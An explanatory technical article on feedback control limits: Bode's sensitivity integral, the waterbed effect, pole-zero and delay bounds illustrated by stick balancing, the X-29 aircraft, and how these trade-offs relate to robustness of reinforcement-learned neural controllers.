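# Feedback limits from Bode's sensitivity integral and the robustness trade-offs of learned controllers

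## What do performance and robustness mean for a feedback controller?

A feedback controller measures what a physical system is doing, compares the measurement with a target and applies a correction. Thermostats, autopilots and the reflexes that keep a person upright all work this way. Control engineers call the physical system, including its actuators and sensors, the plant. Performance is, roughly, how closely the plant keeps to its target in ordinary conditions. Robustness is how well it keeps working when conditions are worse than the designer assumed.

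Performance and robustness trade off against each other. Under Bode's sensitivity integral, a result from the 1940s, a controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies has to amplify them at others. Researchers who train neural networks as controllers have reported a similar-sounding trade-off, in which networks that withstand interference well often do worse when there is none. Whether the two trade-offs are the same depends on what "performance" and "robustness" mean in each case, and the two fields use the words differently.

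### A stick on a hand

A stick balanced on the palm is a small plant that poses most of the control difficulties of a large one. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, model it as a pendulum on a moving cart. The cart, with mass M, represents the arm, and the pendulum, with mass m and effective length l, represents the stick. The person watches a point on the stick at height l₀, and z is that point's sideways displacement. Eyesight is imperfect, so the measurement is y = z + n, where n is sensor noise. The brain is the controller, which turns y into a force u on the cart. The disturbance is the force that draughts and muscle tremor exert on the system.

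For small tilts the equations of motion are nearly linear. When a sine wave enters a stable linear system, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different height and a shift in time. The ratio of the heights is the gain, the shift is the phase, and the two over all frequencies make up the frequency response. A single complex number at each frequency ω holds both, and the transfer function P(s) is the formula that gives this number when s = jω. The frequency response of an unstable plant such as the stick can also be measured, provided that a controller keeps the stick from falling. In Leong and Doyle's model, with a 3.25 kg arm, a 0.1 kg stick and an effective length of 1 m, a force of one newton at 1 Hz makes the top sway by about 1.5 mm. At 2 Hz the sway is only about 0.1 mm.

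Each pole of P(s) corresponds to a mode of the plant, a pattern of motion that grows or dies away at its own rate once started. The upright stick has an unstable pole at p = √((M+m)g/(Ml)), about 3.2 per second with these numbers, so an uncorrected lean doubles every 0.22 seconds. A stick a quarter as long has half the doubling time, which is why a pencil is harder to balance than a broomstick.

A zero describes a motion that the measurement misses. If someone watches a point below l, the stick can swing while that point stays still. The lower the point, the closer this hidden motion comes to the motion that needs correcting. The zero here is at q = √(g/(l−l₀)). Because it is positive, engineers call it unstable, or nonminimum-phase. Plants with such a zero often first move in the wrong direction. Zheng (2024), in the lecture slides *Fundamental Limits*, gives the example of a reversing car,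 whose centre of mass first moves to the wrong side when the driver turns the wheel. Measuring the position of the midpoint of the rear wheels instead removes the unstable zero. Zheng points out that zeros depend on where the sensors and actuators are, whereas poles belong to the plant's own dynamics.

### The choice at a single frequency

Let C be the controller's transfer function, and let d be the disturbance, expressed as the displacement it adds to z. The controller applies u = −C(z + n), so

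z = d − PC(z + n).

The product L = PC is the loop gain, the factor that a signal picks up on one trip around the loop. Collecting the terms in z gives (1 + L)z = d − Ln, or

z = S·d − T·n, with S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

Feedback shrinks the disturbance at frequencies where the sensitivity S has magnitude below 1 and amplifies it where |S| is above 1. The complementary sensitivity T is the gain from sensor noise to the plant's output.

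The two fractions, S and T, add up to 1 for every L, so no choice of C can make both small at the same frequency. Suppose a draught and the sensor noise both have a component at 1 Hz, and the designer wants to cut the draught's effect to a tenth. Then |S| = 0.1 and |T| must be at least 0.9, so nearly all the noise at 1 Hz gets through. A controller that doesn't use its sensor has L = 0 and T = 0, so it lets in no noise, but S = 1 and the draught's effect isn't reduced.

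S and T can both be large even though S + T = 1, because they are complex numbers. At L = −0.9, S = 10 and T = −9, so a badly tuned loop can amplify the draught tenfold and the noise ninefold at the same frequency.

Designers can usually handle both disturbances and sensor noise because disturbances tend to be slow and noise fast. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, describes the standard approach: high loop gain at low frequencies, low loop gain at high frequencies, and a gradual decrease in between. Most problems arise in the middle range, where the gain is decreasing.

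### Distance from instability

If L = −1 at some frequency, a sine wave at that frequency travels around the loop and returns with its original amplitude and phase, because the controller subtracts what it measures. The wave then continues with nothing driving it. For a stable loop, the distance from L to −1 shows how much L can change before the loop sustains such an oscillation. This distance is |1 + L| = 1/|S|. Its smallest value over all frequencies is the stability margin, 1/M_S, where M_S is the peak of |S|.

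Engineers also use two older measures, the gain margin, which is the factor by which L can grow before the loop goes unstable, and the phase margin, which is the extra phase lag it can tolerate. Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, analyse a slow plant with an unstable zero and a controller tuned by a classical rule. M_S is 3.92, so the loop passes within about 0.26 of −1. The gain margin is 1.63 and the phase margin 19.4 degrees, and a further delay of 1.44 seconds would destabilise the loop. Their rule of thumb is to keep M_S below about 2, which guarantees a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of at least 29 degrees. Good gain and phase margins do not guarantee a low M_S, however, and Grauer notes that a loop can have both and still have arbitrarily poor robustness to a simultaneous change in gain and phase.

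T can be interpreted similarly. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) shows that the loop stays stable if the error in the plant model, ΔP, is itself stable and the relative error, |ΔP|/|P|, is below 1/|T| at every frequency. If |T| = 4 at some frequency, this condition requires the model's relative error there to be below 25%.

### Average disturbances and the worst one

S and T are curves, but comparing controllers requires numbers. Let G be the transfer function from the disturbance to the output of interest. There are two common ways to reduce G to a number.

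The nominal cost is an average. It supposes ordinary random disturbances, with equal power at all frequencies, and measures the typical size of the output:

‖G‖₂ = √( (1/2π) ∫ |G(jω)|² dω ).

This is the H2 norm, and the classical LQG design method minimises its square. The worst-case gain, or H-infinity norm, is the peak of |G(jω)|. It is also the largest ratio of output size to disturbance size over all disturbances of finite energy. A signal's energy is the integral of its square, and its size is the square root of its energy.

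Two systems can have the same worst-case gain but very different H2 norms. Skogestad and Postlethwaite compare 1/(εs+1) with εs/(s²+εs+1), which both have a worst-case gain of exactly 1. For ε = 0.01, the H2 norm is about 7 for the first system and 0.07 for the second, because the second responds almost only to frequencies in a narrow band around 1 radian per second. Random disturbances hardly move it, but an adversary who sustains a disturbance at that frequency can eventually produce an output as large as the input.

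If the disturbance has spectrum W, the output's energy is (1/2π) ∫ |G(jω)|²|W(jω)|² dω. Each unit of disturbance energy at frequency ω produces |G(jω)|² units of energy at the output, so an opponent with a fixed amount of energy does best by concentrating it where |G| peaks. A true sine wave lasts forever and has infinite energy, but a long stretch of one comes close to the full gain, as *Computation of lower bounds for the induced L2 norm of LPV systems* (2014) notes. The opponent does not need a model of the plant to find the peak. *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (2026) describes an iterative procedure whose successive experiments converge on it.

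G depends on where the attacker adds the disturbance. It is S for a displacement added at the output, PS for a force on the cart, and T for a corrupted sensor. In the example that Leong and Doyle plot, |T| peaks between 1 and 2 Hz, the range in which sticks wobble when people balance them. Shaking the balancer's view would therefore disrupt the balancing most at about that frequency.

### Controllers that come out of training

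A neural policy is a controller that uses a trained neural network to compute the action from the observation. It is usually trained by reinforcement learning. The network controls the plant, most often in simulation, and a reward function scores each step. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return, which is the sum of these scores. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, trained policies on a simulated version of the stick, using a camera as the sensor. An episode lasts at most ten seconds and ends early if the cart strays more than 0.6 m or the pole tilts more than 15 degrees.

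Strictly speaking, a neural policy has no S or T, because a nonlinear controller's gain can change with the size of the signal. The worst-case gain is still defined, because it depends only on the energy of the input and output signals. Engineers can also measure a frequency response around one operating condition. *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control* (2025) reports such measurements on a real magnetic levitation platform, where the neural controllers closely imitated the manufacturer's controller but were slightly less robust overall.

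Much of the work on robustness in reinforcement learning uses a different test. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) let an adversary show the policy some ν(s), from a permitted set B(s) of nearby states, instead of the true state s. Under this observation perturbation, the plant still evolves from the true s. The policy's natural return is its return without the adversary, and its attacked return is the minimum return over all permitted ν. Experimenters can run only the attacks they have, so the figure they publish is an upper bound on that minimum.

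An observation perturbation enters the loop at the same point as the sensor noise n, so attacked return is related to the peak of |T|, but the two are not equivalent. The adversary's limit typically applies afresh at every step, whereas the H-infinity norm assumes a single limit on the perturbation's total energy over the whole run. When the perturbation's amplitude is capped instead, the corresponding worst-case gain for a linear loop is the integral of the absolute impulse response, which is never smaller than the H-infinity norm and can be larger. Return also doesn't necessarily measure the size of the loop's response, since a reward of one point per upright step gives the same return to a motionless stick and to one that sways through ten degrees.

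### Three things called robust

*Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) models the plant as y = (P + Δ)u + n, where n is an unknown signal and Δ is an unknown error in the model. A controller can therefore be robust to n or to Δ, and reinforcement learning has added a third meaning of robustness.

| A "robust" controller has | What goes wrong | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
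| Low amplification of disturbances | Unknown signals enter the loop | Peaks of \|S\| and \|T\|, worst-case gain |
| Tolerance of plant-model error | The plant differs from the model or simulator | Gain, phase and stability margins; return on an altered plant |
| High return under corrupted observations | The policy receives a false state | Attacked return |

Work on neural policies covers all of these. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) addresses model error. Its method alternates between a training step that raises the reward and a step that moves the network back into a set of controllers with a guaranteed disk margin, which is a tolerance for simultaneous gain and phase errors. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows what happens without that tolerance. A pendulum controller from an oversimplified simulation failed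 to transfer to the real device, while one from a more detailed simulation balanced it and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of more than sixty tasks that can corrupt observations, actions or the environment itself. The paper attributes part of the fragility of existing robust policies to the habit of designing for only one type of disruption.

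In a linear loop, amplification and model error are closely related because S and T govern both. High return under corrupted observations can conflict with handling either well. For example, observation perturbations cannot affect the controller that ignores its sensor, so its attacked return equals its natural return. But it also rejects no disturbances, and it fails at once on the stick. Any policy whose training rewards insensitivity to small changes in the observation could plausibly show a milder version of this, with |T| falling and S moving towards 1. Some loss of ordinary performance would then follow from S + T = 1. But Zhang and colleagues found that their robust training noticeably improved the natural return in a number of environments, so the loss is not universal.

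When a neural policy becomes more robust but performs worse in ordinary conditions, the cause may be a physical limit or a training artifact. The plant, its sensors and the disturbances set a physical limit, which no training can remove. A training artifact is a shortfall that a different objective, algorithm, architecture or dataset would remove on the same plant. Testing one controller cannot show which of the two is the cause. Skogestad and Postlethwaite make this point about simulation studies, which always involve a particular controller and so cannot show whether a poor result is fundamental.

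This confusion has also caused problems for engineers working without neural networks. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, was so unstable in pitch that its control laws could not meet the military's usual robustness requirements. Grauer quotes the control engineer Gunter Stein as saying that the design teams "argued for years". They argued about what one team or the other was doing wrong, but a short calculation with Bode's integral would have shown at the start that the aircraft itself was marginal.

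## Why does rejecting disturbances at some frequencies amplify them at others?

The identity S + T = 1 applies at each frequency separately, so it does not rule out a controller that keeps |S| below 1 at every frequency and lets sensor noise through. Such a controller is almost never possible in practice, because corrections come late. A controller reacts to what it has already measured, and the plant then takes time to respond. A late correction still roughly cancels a slow disturbance, but a fast disturbance may have changed sign before the correction takes effect, in which case the correction adds to it.

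### A tank with one gain

Suppose someone checks the water level in a tank once a minute. Let x(t) be the height above the target at minute t, u(t) the change the controller makes, and d(t) an unplanned inflow:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d(t).

The controller removes a fixed fraction of the excess, u(t) = −kx(t). Without further inflow, the excess is multiplied by 1 − k each minute, so the loop is stable for any k between 0 and 2.

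To find S, compare x with v, the level the tank would have with no controller, which obeys v(t+1) = v(t) + d(t). If z stands for a step one minute ahead, then (z − 1)v = d and (z − 1 + k)x = d. Dividing one by the other gives x = S·v, with

S = (z − 1)/(z − 1 + k).

For a sine wave of frequency θ, in radians per step, z = e^(jθ), where θ runs from 0 to π. At θ = π the signal changes sign at every step, which is the fastest variation that readings once a minute can represent. |S| rises steadily with θ and peaks at 2/(2 − k) when θ = π.

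| Gain k | \|S\| for a one-hour cycle | Frequency where \|S\| = 1 (radians per step) | Peak of \|S\| | Average of ln\|S\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0 |
| 0.758 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 0 |

A higher gain rejects the slow cycle better but amplifies the fastest one more. For example, when k = 1, the controller removes all the excess it has just measured, so x(t+1) = v(t+1) − v(t). If v alternates between +1 cm and −1 cm, the controller responds to the +1 cm by taking out 1 cm just as v falls to −1 cm, which leaves the tank at −2 cm.

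The last column of the table is exactly zero, and it would be zero for any other stable gain. ln|S| equals ln|e^(jθ) − 1| − ln|e^(jθ) − (1 − k)|, a difference of two terms of the form ln|e^(jθ) − a|. When |a| is below 1, the term equals −(a cos θ + a² cos 2θ/2 + a³ cos 3θ/3 + …), and every cosine averages to zero over a full turn. The average is also zero when |a| is 1, but it is ln|a| when |a| is above 1. Here a is 1 in the first term and 1 − k in the second, and |1 − k| is below 1 for any stable gain, so both terms and their difference ln|S| average to zero.

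Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, use the same identity to prove the general result for sampled time. S is a ratio of products of such factors. The open-loop poles, which are the poles of L, appear in the numerator, and the closed-loop poles appear in the denominator. If the closed loop is stable, the denominator averages to zero. Only the unstable poles of L, those with |pᵢ| > 1, are left:

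(1/π) ∫₀^π ln|S(e^(jθ))| dθ = Σ ln|pᵢ|.

One example is a magnetic levitation system with an unstable pole of magnitude 1.2214. The average of ln|S| is 0.2, so any controller that stabilises the system amplifies disturbances by 22% on average, taking the geometric mean over frequency.

The result holds only if the loop has at least one step of delay. If a controller could measure and correct in the same instant, and L were 1 at all frequencies, S would be 1/2 everywhere and nothing would be amplified. Emami-Naeini and de Roover's theorem, as stated, would include this case, but their proof does not cover it.

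### Bode's integral in continuous time

Bode published his version in 1945, for electronic amplifiers. Mohtadi, in *Bode's integral theorem for discrete-time systems*, quotes his wording: "the average regeneration and degeneration over the complete frequency spectrum is zero". Regeneration is amplification by feedback, and degeneration is reduction. Freudenberg and Looze extended the result to unstable plants in the 1980s. The modern form, as Schuster (2025), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, gives it, is

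∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unstable poles of L. It has three conditions. The loop is linear, with L a ratio of two polynomials in s. The closed loop is stable. And L has at least two more poles than zeros, so that the loop gain falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. There is no condition on how anyone designed the controller. Unstable poles in the controller count as well as those in the plant, since both are part of L.

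For a stable plant with a stable controller, the right-hand side is zero, so on a plot of ln|S| against frequency, the area below zero equals the area above it. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing |S| down in one place makes it rise in another. The areas match only on a linear frequency axis. On the logarithmic axis engineers normally use, the region of amplification looks smaller than it is.

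Schuster gives a geometric reason for the condition on poles and zeros. Each excess pole eventually adds 90 degrees of lag, so with two of them L approaches a small negative number at high frequencies. The correction then arrives half a cycle late and reinforces the disturbance. If L = −0.1, for instance, then 1 + L = 0.9 and |S| is about 1.11.

With only one excess pole the lag stops at 90 degrees, and the formula acquires a correction term:

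∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pᵢ) − πκ/2, where κ is the limit of sL(s) as s goes to infinity.

The tank is an example if a sensor reads its level continuously. The level's rate of change is then u + d, and u = −Kx gives L = K/s and S = s/(s + K). The integral is −πK/2 and |S| is below 1 at every frequency, so there is no waterbed effect. This assumes that the pump responds instantly. If the pump has a response time τ, then L = K/(s(τs + 1)), which has two excess poles, and the integral is zero no matter how small τ is. A pure time delay also makes the integral zero.

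### The proof

The standard proof integrates ln S(s) around the edge of the right half of the complex plane. In *Proofs of Bode's Integral Theorem*, Chen (2023) works through the case of a single real unstable pole p.

Since the closed loop is stable, S has no poles in the right half-plane. It has one zero there, at p, because L is infinite at p and S = 1/(1 + L). So ln S is analytic, meaning that it has a complex derivative, everywhere in the right half-plane except at p. By Cauchy's theorem, the integral of a function around a closed path is zero if the function is analytic on and inside the path. Chen's path goes up the imaginary axis from −jR to jR and returns along a large semicircle of radius R. It also detours from the imaginary axis along the real axis to p, once around p, and back, so that p is outside the path.

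Now add up the pieces. Far from the origin L is small, so on the semicircle ln S = −ln(1 + L) ≈ −L. With two excess poles, |L| is at most some constant c divided by R². The semicircle has length πR, so it contributes at most πc/R, which vanishes as R grows. (With one excess pole, L ≈ κ/s, and the semicircle contributes jπκ however large R is. This is the source of the correction term.)

On the detour, S equals s − p times a factor with no zeros or poles there. Going around p once changes the phase of s − p by a full turn, so ln S on the way back differs by 2πj from its value on the way out. The integrals along the two legs cancel except for this difference, integrated over a length p, so the detour contributes −2πjp.

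All the pieces sum to zero, so the imaginary axis must contribute +2πjp. S(−jω) is the complex conjugate of S(jω), so their phases cancel and the axis integral equals 2j ∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω. Dividing by 2j gives ∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = πp. If there are several unstable poles, their contributions add, and the imaginary parts of complex pairs cancel.

*Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (Frazzoli, 2011) avoids the detour around p by multiplying S by (s + p)/(s − p). This factor cancels the zero of S at p, and because it has magnitude 1 on the imaginary axis, it leaves |S| unchanged there. The term πp then comes from the integral along the semicircle.

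Most mechanical loops easily satisfy the condition on poles and zeros. Chen notes in lecture slides that a motor commonly takes a force or torque as its input and produces a velocity or a position. Going from force to position gives two excess poles, even without any lag in the electronics. L also doesn't have to be a ratio of polynomials. Ariaei, Jonckheere and Chang (2022), in *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems*, prove the same formula for controllers with fractional-order derivatives and integrals, provided that the loop gain falls faster than 1/s.

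### Open-loop and closed-loop speed

There is also a proof that needs only ordinary calculus. For real numbers a and b,

∫₀^∞ ln|(jω − a)/(jω − b)| dω = (π/2)(|a| − |b|).

As in sampled time, S is a product of such ratios, with an open-loop pole pᵢ in the numerator and a closed-loop pole p̃ᵢ in the denominator. For a stable L, the integral of ln|S| is therefore (π/2)(Σp̃ᵢ − Σpᵢ). Modes decay faster when their poles are further left, so Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in the continuous-time companion to their sampled-time paper, interpret the integral as a comparison of open-loop and closed-loop speeds. The more the controller speeds up the system, the more negative the integral and the greater the net rejection. Unstable poles in L add the usual π Σ Re(pᵢ) to the integral.

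The continuous tank fits this reading. Its pole moves from 0 to −K, and the integral is −πK/2. Their example is L = (s + 1)/s², where two poles move from 0 to points with real part −0.5, and the integral is −π/2. This loop still amplifies disturbances at all frequencies above 1 radian per second, where |S| exceeds 1 and peaks at about 1.15.

Emami-Naeini and de Roover seem to overstate the link to speed when they present it as a fundamental result that earlier derivations had masked. When the loop has at least two more poles than zeros, the open-loop and closed-loop polynomials share their two leading coefficients, so the sum of the poles cannot change. The speed term is then zero for every controller, leaving only Bode's formula. They themselves show that their pole shift equals the old constant κ. There is no speed term in sampled time either.

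Still, the reading explains what κ means and makes the usual case easier to picture. When the sum of the poles is fixed, a controller can make one mode faster only by making another slower. The tank with a slow pump, for example, has open-loop poles at 0 and −1/τ. As K rises, the slow pole speeds up and the fast one slows down until they meet at −1/(2τ). Raising K further makes the level oscillate faster but does not make the oscillation die away sooner.

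### Why the frequency range matters

The continuous-time integral alone is a mild restriction. Suppose a designer wants |S| = 0.1 at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second on a stable plant. The area between ln|S| and zero over that range is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the designer spreads the amplification evenly over the next 1,000 radians per second, ln|S| there is 0.0023, and disturbances grow by less than a quarter of a percent. With no limit on the frequency range, the amplification at each frequency can be made arbitrarily small.

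Stein (2003) explains why real hardware cannot hold |S| just above 1 over a wide range of frequencies. The loop gain would have to follow a circle around −1, with a radius just under 1, throughout that range. This requires the loop gain to become small in a very precise way at high frequencies, where no physical system is that predictable. Structures flex, computers sample at finite rates, and the plant has fast dynamics that nobody has modelled.

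Stein defines the available bandwidth, Ωₐ, as the frequency range over which the designer can keep the loop gain close to its intended shape. Above Ωₐ, the designer can guarantee only that the loop gain falls off quickly. The hardware determines Ωₐ, and the choice of controller or design method does not change it. Nearly all the rejection and amplification must therefore occur between 0 and Ωₐ.

A lower bound on the peak follows directly. Suppose the designer demands |S| ≤ α up to a frequency ω₁, and let M be the largest value of |S| between ω₁ and Ωₐ. The integral up to ω₁ is at most −ω₁ ln(1/α), and from ω₁ to Ωₐ it is at most (Ωₐ − ω₁) ln M. Let ε be the most that the tail beyond Ωₐ can contribute. The three parts must add up to π Σ Re(pᵢ), so

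ln M ≥ [π Σ Re(pᵢ) + ω₁ ln(1/α) − ε] / (Ωₐ − ω₁).

The peak M is higher when the plant is more unstable and when the rejection is deeper or covers a wider range of frequencies. It is lower when more bandwidth is available. For a stable plant with a negligible tail and tenfold rejection, M is at least 1.29 if the rejection covers a tenth of the available bandwidth, 3.2 if it covers a third, and 10 if it covers half. Keeping the peak below 2, the usual rule of thumb, limits tenfold rejection to at most 23% of the available bandwidth.

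The tail is not always negligible. If the loop gain is 0.1 at Ωₐ and falls as 1/ω² from there, ε can be as large as 0.1Ωₐ, and the bound of 1.29 above drops to 1.15. So when the demands are modest, a reliable bound requires accurate knowledge of the loop near Ωₐ.

In sampled time the frequency range is finite, so the bound needs neither a tail nor a separate bandwidth assumption. For a stable plant it becomes M ≥ (1/α)^(2/(N−2)), where N is the number of samples per cycle at the highest frequency the designer wants to reject. With tenfold rejection (α = 0.1), the minimum peak M is 3.2 for 6 samples per cycle, 1.33 for 18 and 1.15 for 36. Mohtadi puts the point of diminishing returns at about 18 samples per cycle and suggests that this is probably the real reason practitioners usually sample about ten times per time constant of the plant.

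With k = 1, the tank's |S| is at most about 0.10 for cycles of an hour or longer. For that much rejection, the bound allows a peak as low as 1.08, but the actual peak is 2. Most of that peak comes from using a single gain, which cannot spread the amplification evenly. A more complex controller could come much closer to 1.08.

### The X-29

In his lecture, Stein complains partly about how engineers learn this subject. As a student, he saw the integral for stable plants only once, in an optional reading, and he didn't see the version for unstable plants until 1983. He compares the integral of ln|S| to dirt that a designer digging a ditch can move but never get rid of. A designer using a shovel can see where the dirt is going, but one using automated design software can easily dig too deep and pile the dirt up at frequencies where the hardware cannot support it.

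His introductory example is balancing a broomstick. He puts a person's available bandwidth at about 2 Hz and assumes that the person keeps |S| flat and as low as possible across that range. The integral then gives a minimum |S| of exp(πp/Ωₐ), where p = √(g/L) for a stick of length L with all its mass at the top. This minimum is 2.2 for a 1 m stick, 4.8 for 25 cm and 12 for 10 cm. At 12, the loop passes within about 0.08 of −1, and a very small timing error will make the stick fall.

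The X-29 aircraft posed a similar control problem, but with better hardware. An aircraft is unstable in pitch if the lift acts ahead of the centre of gravity, because any nose-up motion then produces more nose-up force. Designers accept some instability because it reduces drag and weight, and the X-29's designers wanted it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds. But the point where lift acts moves forward at lower speeds, which gave the aircraft an unstable pole as large as p = 6 per second. Without corrective control, a pitch error would double in about 0.12 seconds. Stein likens flying the aircraft by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

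To find the available bandwidth, he checks each component in the loop. The sensors were good to 120 radians per second or more, the airflow over the control surfaces was predictable to about 100, and the hydraulic actuators were usable to about 70. The flight computers, which updated 80 times a second, passed signals accurately only up to 30 or 40. The fuselage began to bend at about 40, though the frequency shifted with fuel, payload and manoeuvres. The available bandwidth, Ωₐ, was therefore about 40 radians per second.

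The aircraft also had to follow its commands at low frequencies. Stein assumes that |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁ = 3 radians per second, stays flat up to Ωₐ and equals 1 beyond. For this shape the integral fixes the height of the flat part:

s_min = exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ) = exp((18.85 + 3)/40) ≈ 1.73.

Stein reads a value of about 1.75 from his plot. When he worked out a realisable loop with this shape, the largest phase margin he could get was 35 degrees. The military specification required a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 dB, or a factor of 2.

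By the same formula, the designers could have done little about it. If they had given up all rejection at low frequencies, with Ω₁ = 0, the peak would still have been 1.60 and the phase margin about 36 degrees. To reach 45 degrees with the original shape, they would have needed an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second, twice what the airframe and computers allowed. The shortfall was a physical limit, and the X-29 flew only because it received special relief from the specification. The loop that engineers measured in flight was very close to the one Stein derived from the integral, and the aircraft completed 374 flights without incident. Stein concludes that available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, whereas the X-29's was less than seven times.

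Available bandwidth can also shrink while a system is running. An actuator has a maximum speed, so it can follow a command only if the command's amplitude times its frequency stays below that limit. Large commands therefore leave less bandwidth than small ones. In Stein's simulation of the X-29, small step commands produced an overshoot of about 100%, as expected from its high |S|. With slightly larger commands, the actuators reached their maximum speed and the aircraft diverged. A prototype of the Saab JAS-39 Gripen, which was about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in February 1989, and investigators blamed oscillations involving saturated actuators. Saab redesigned the control laws, lost another aircraft to similar causes in 1993, and succeeded with a further redesign.

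Slow actuators can fail to control even a slow instability. From the final rise in power at Chernobyl, Stein estimates that the reactor had an unstable pole of between 1.5 and 2 per second. This is equivalent to the instability of a ten-foot stick, which most people could balance. The automatic controller inserted all the control rods available to it at their maximum speed, but the power still rose to an estimated hundred times the reactor's rated capacity.

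## How much worse do unstable dynamics, wrong-way responses and delay make it?

Bode's integral depends on the plant only through its unstable poles. For someone balancing a stick, watching a point near the hand instead of the top, or reacting in half a second instead of a tenth, makes the task much harder but leaves the integral unchanged. The integral doesn't capture this difficulty because the relevant limits come from a few points in the complex plane where the plant alone fixes S and T.

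### Where S and T are fixed

When s is a positive real number instead of jω, a transfer function gives the response to a growing exponential e^(st). Two such exponentials matter for the stick. It falls as e^(pt) when nobody corrects it, and e^(qt) describes the hidden motion in which it swings while the watched point stays still.

Suppose the stick falls as z = e^(pt) and the sensor noise is n = −e^(pt). The measurement y = z + n is then zero, so the controller does nothing and the stick keeps falling. Since z = −T·n, T must equal 1 at s = p, so S = 1 − T must equal 0 there.

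Now let the disturbance be d = e^(qt). A linear controller responds with a force of the same form, which does not move the watched point. The whole disturbance remains, so S = 1 and T = 0 at s = q.

The lecture slides for Automatic Control LTH's *FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019) get the same values from the formulas for S and T. P is infinite at p, so T = PC/(1 + PC) equals 1 there, and P is zero at q, so S = 1/(1 + PC) equals 1 there. These interpolation constraints hold for every linear controller that stabilises the loop.

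A controller can't stabilise the plant by using a zero at p to cancel the unstable pole. Åström works through an example with P = 1/(s − 1) and C = (s − 1)/s. The product is L = 1/s, which has no unstable pole, and the output follows a change of target smoothly. But the response to a force on the plant is PS = s/((s + 1)(s − 1)), which still has the pole at 1, so the slightest push starts a growing motion that the controller never corrects.

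### From one point to a peak

The value of T at s = p limits the frequency response, even though no real input can grow exponentially forever. By the maximum modulus principle, a stable transfer function's magnitude anywhere in the right half-plane is no greater than its peak on the imaginary axis, which is the peak of its frequency response. Since T = 1 at p, |T| must reach at least 1 at some frequency.

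An unstable zero raises this minimum, because T must then be 0 at q and 1 at p. To find out by how much, multiply T by (q + s)/(q − s). The product is still stable, because T's own zero at q cancels the new denominator. The factor has magnitude 1 on the imaginary axis, so the peak hasn't changed. But at s = p the product equals (q + p)/(q − p), and the maximum modulus principle gives

peak of |T| ≥ |q + p| / |q − p|.

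The same argument applied to S, with the factor (s + p)/(s − p) and the point q, gives the same bound. If the pole and the zero are close together, both peaks are large for every controller.

A delay of τ seconds puts a factor e^(−sτ) into L, and so into T. This factor also has magnitude 1 on the imaginary axis. Removing it multiplies the value at p by e^(pτ). Leong and Doyle combine the two effects:

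ln(peak of |T|) ≥ pτ + ln|(q + p)/(q − p)|,

where the last term drops out if there is no unstable zero. The delay term has a simple interpretation: e^(pτ) is the factor by which an uncorrected error grows while the controller waits for its correction to take effect. Åström gives e^(pτ) as a lower bound on the peak of |S| as well.

### Where to look when balancing a stick

Xu and colleagues simulated a 0.1 kg pole of length l = 1 m on a 1 kg cart. This system has an unstable pole at p = √(1.1 × 9.81) ≈ 3.28 per second. Its zero, q = √(g/(l − l₀)), depends on the height l₀ of the observed point.

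| Height of watched point | Zero q (per second) | Minimum peak of \|T\|, no delay | Minimum peak of \|T\|, 0.2 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | none | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 m | 9.9 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 m | 7.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 m | 5.7 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 m | 4.4 | 6.7 | 13 |
| 0 m (the cart) | 3.1 | 42 | 81 |

Looking 30 cm below the top nearly quadruples the minimum worst-case gain from sensor noise. The higher gain also reduces how much model error the controller can tolerate. Where |T| is 3.7, the earlier condition for tolerating model error allows a relative error of only 27%, and where |T| is 42, it allows 2.4%. Xu and colleagues derive a sampled-time version of the bound, which at their 50 readings a second is 4 or 5% higher than these values of |T|.

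The worst point to measure is about 9 cm up the pole, where q = p and the bound is infinite. This point is the joint centre of mass of the cart and pole. Its sideways motion depends only on the force on the cart and is the same whether the pole is upright or falling, so measuring it gives no information about the lean. If the pole is very light, this point moves down to the cart, which is why Schuster describes a light rod as "impossible" to stabilise from the cart's position.

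Better processing of the same measurement doesn't help. In a related example, Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997) estimate a pendulum's angle from the position of its carriage in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*. Errors of about 1% in the input become errors of about 50% in the estimated angle, whatever the estimator. They recommend working on a sensor that measures the angle directly rather than a better estimator.

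Leong and Doyle suggest trying the stick experiment at home with an extendable pointer. Balancing is harder when looking at a low point on the stick, especially if a cap hides the top from peripheral vision. They also observe that this is much harder than balancing a shorter stick while watching its top, which is consistent with the formula. With a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, the bound is 4.0 for a half-metre stick watched at the top and 18 for a metre stick watched halfway up. Weight hardly matters, since the mass of a 20 kg gym bar raises p by only about 10% when a 70 kg person balances it using the whole body.

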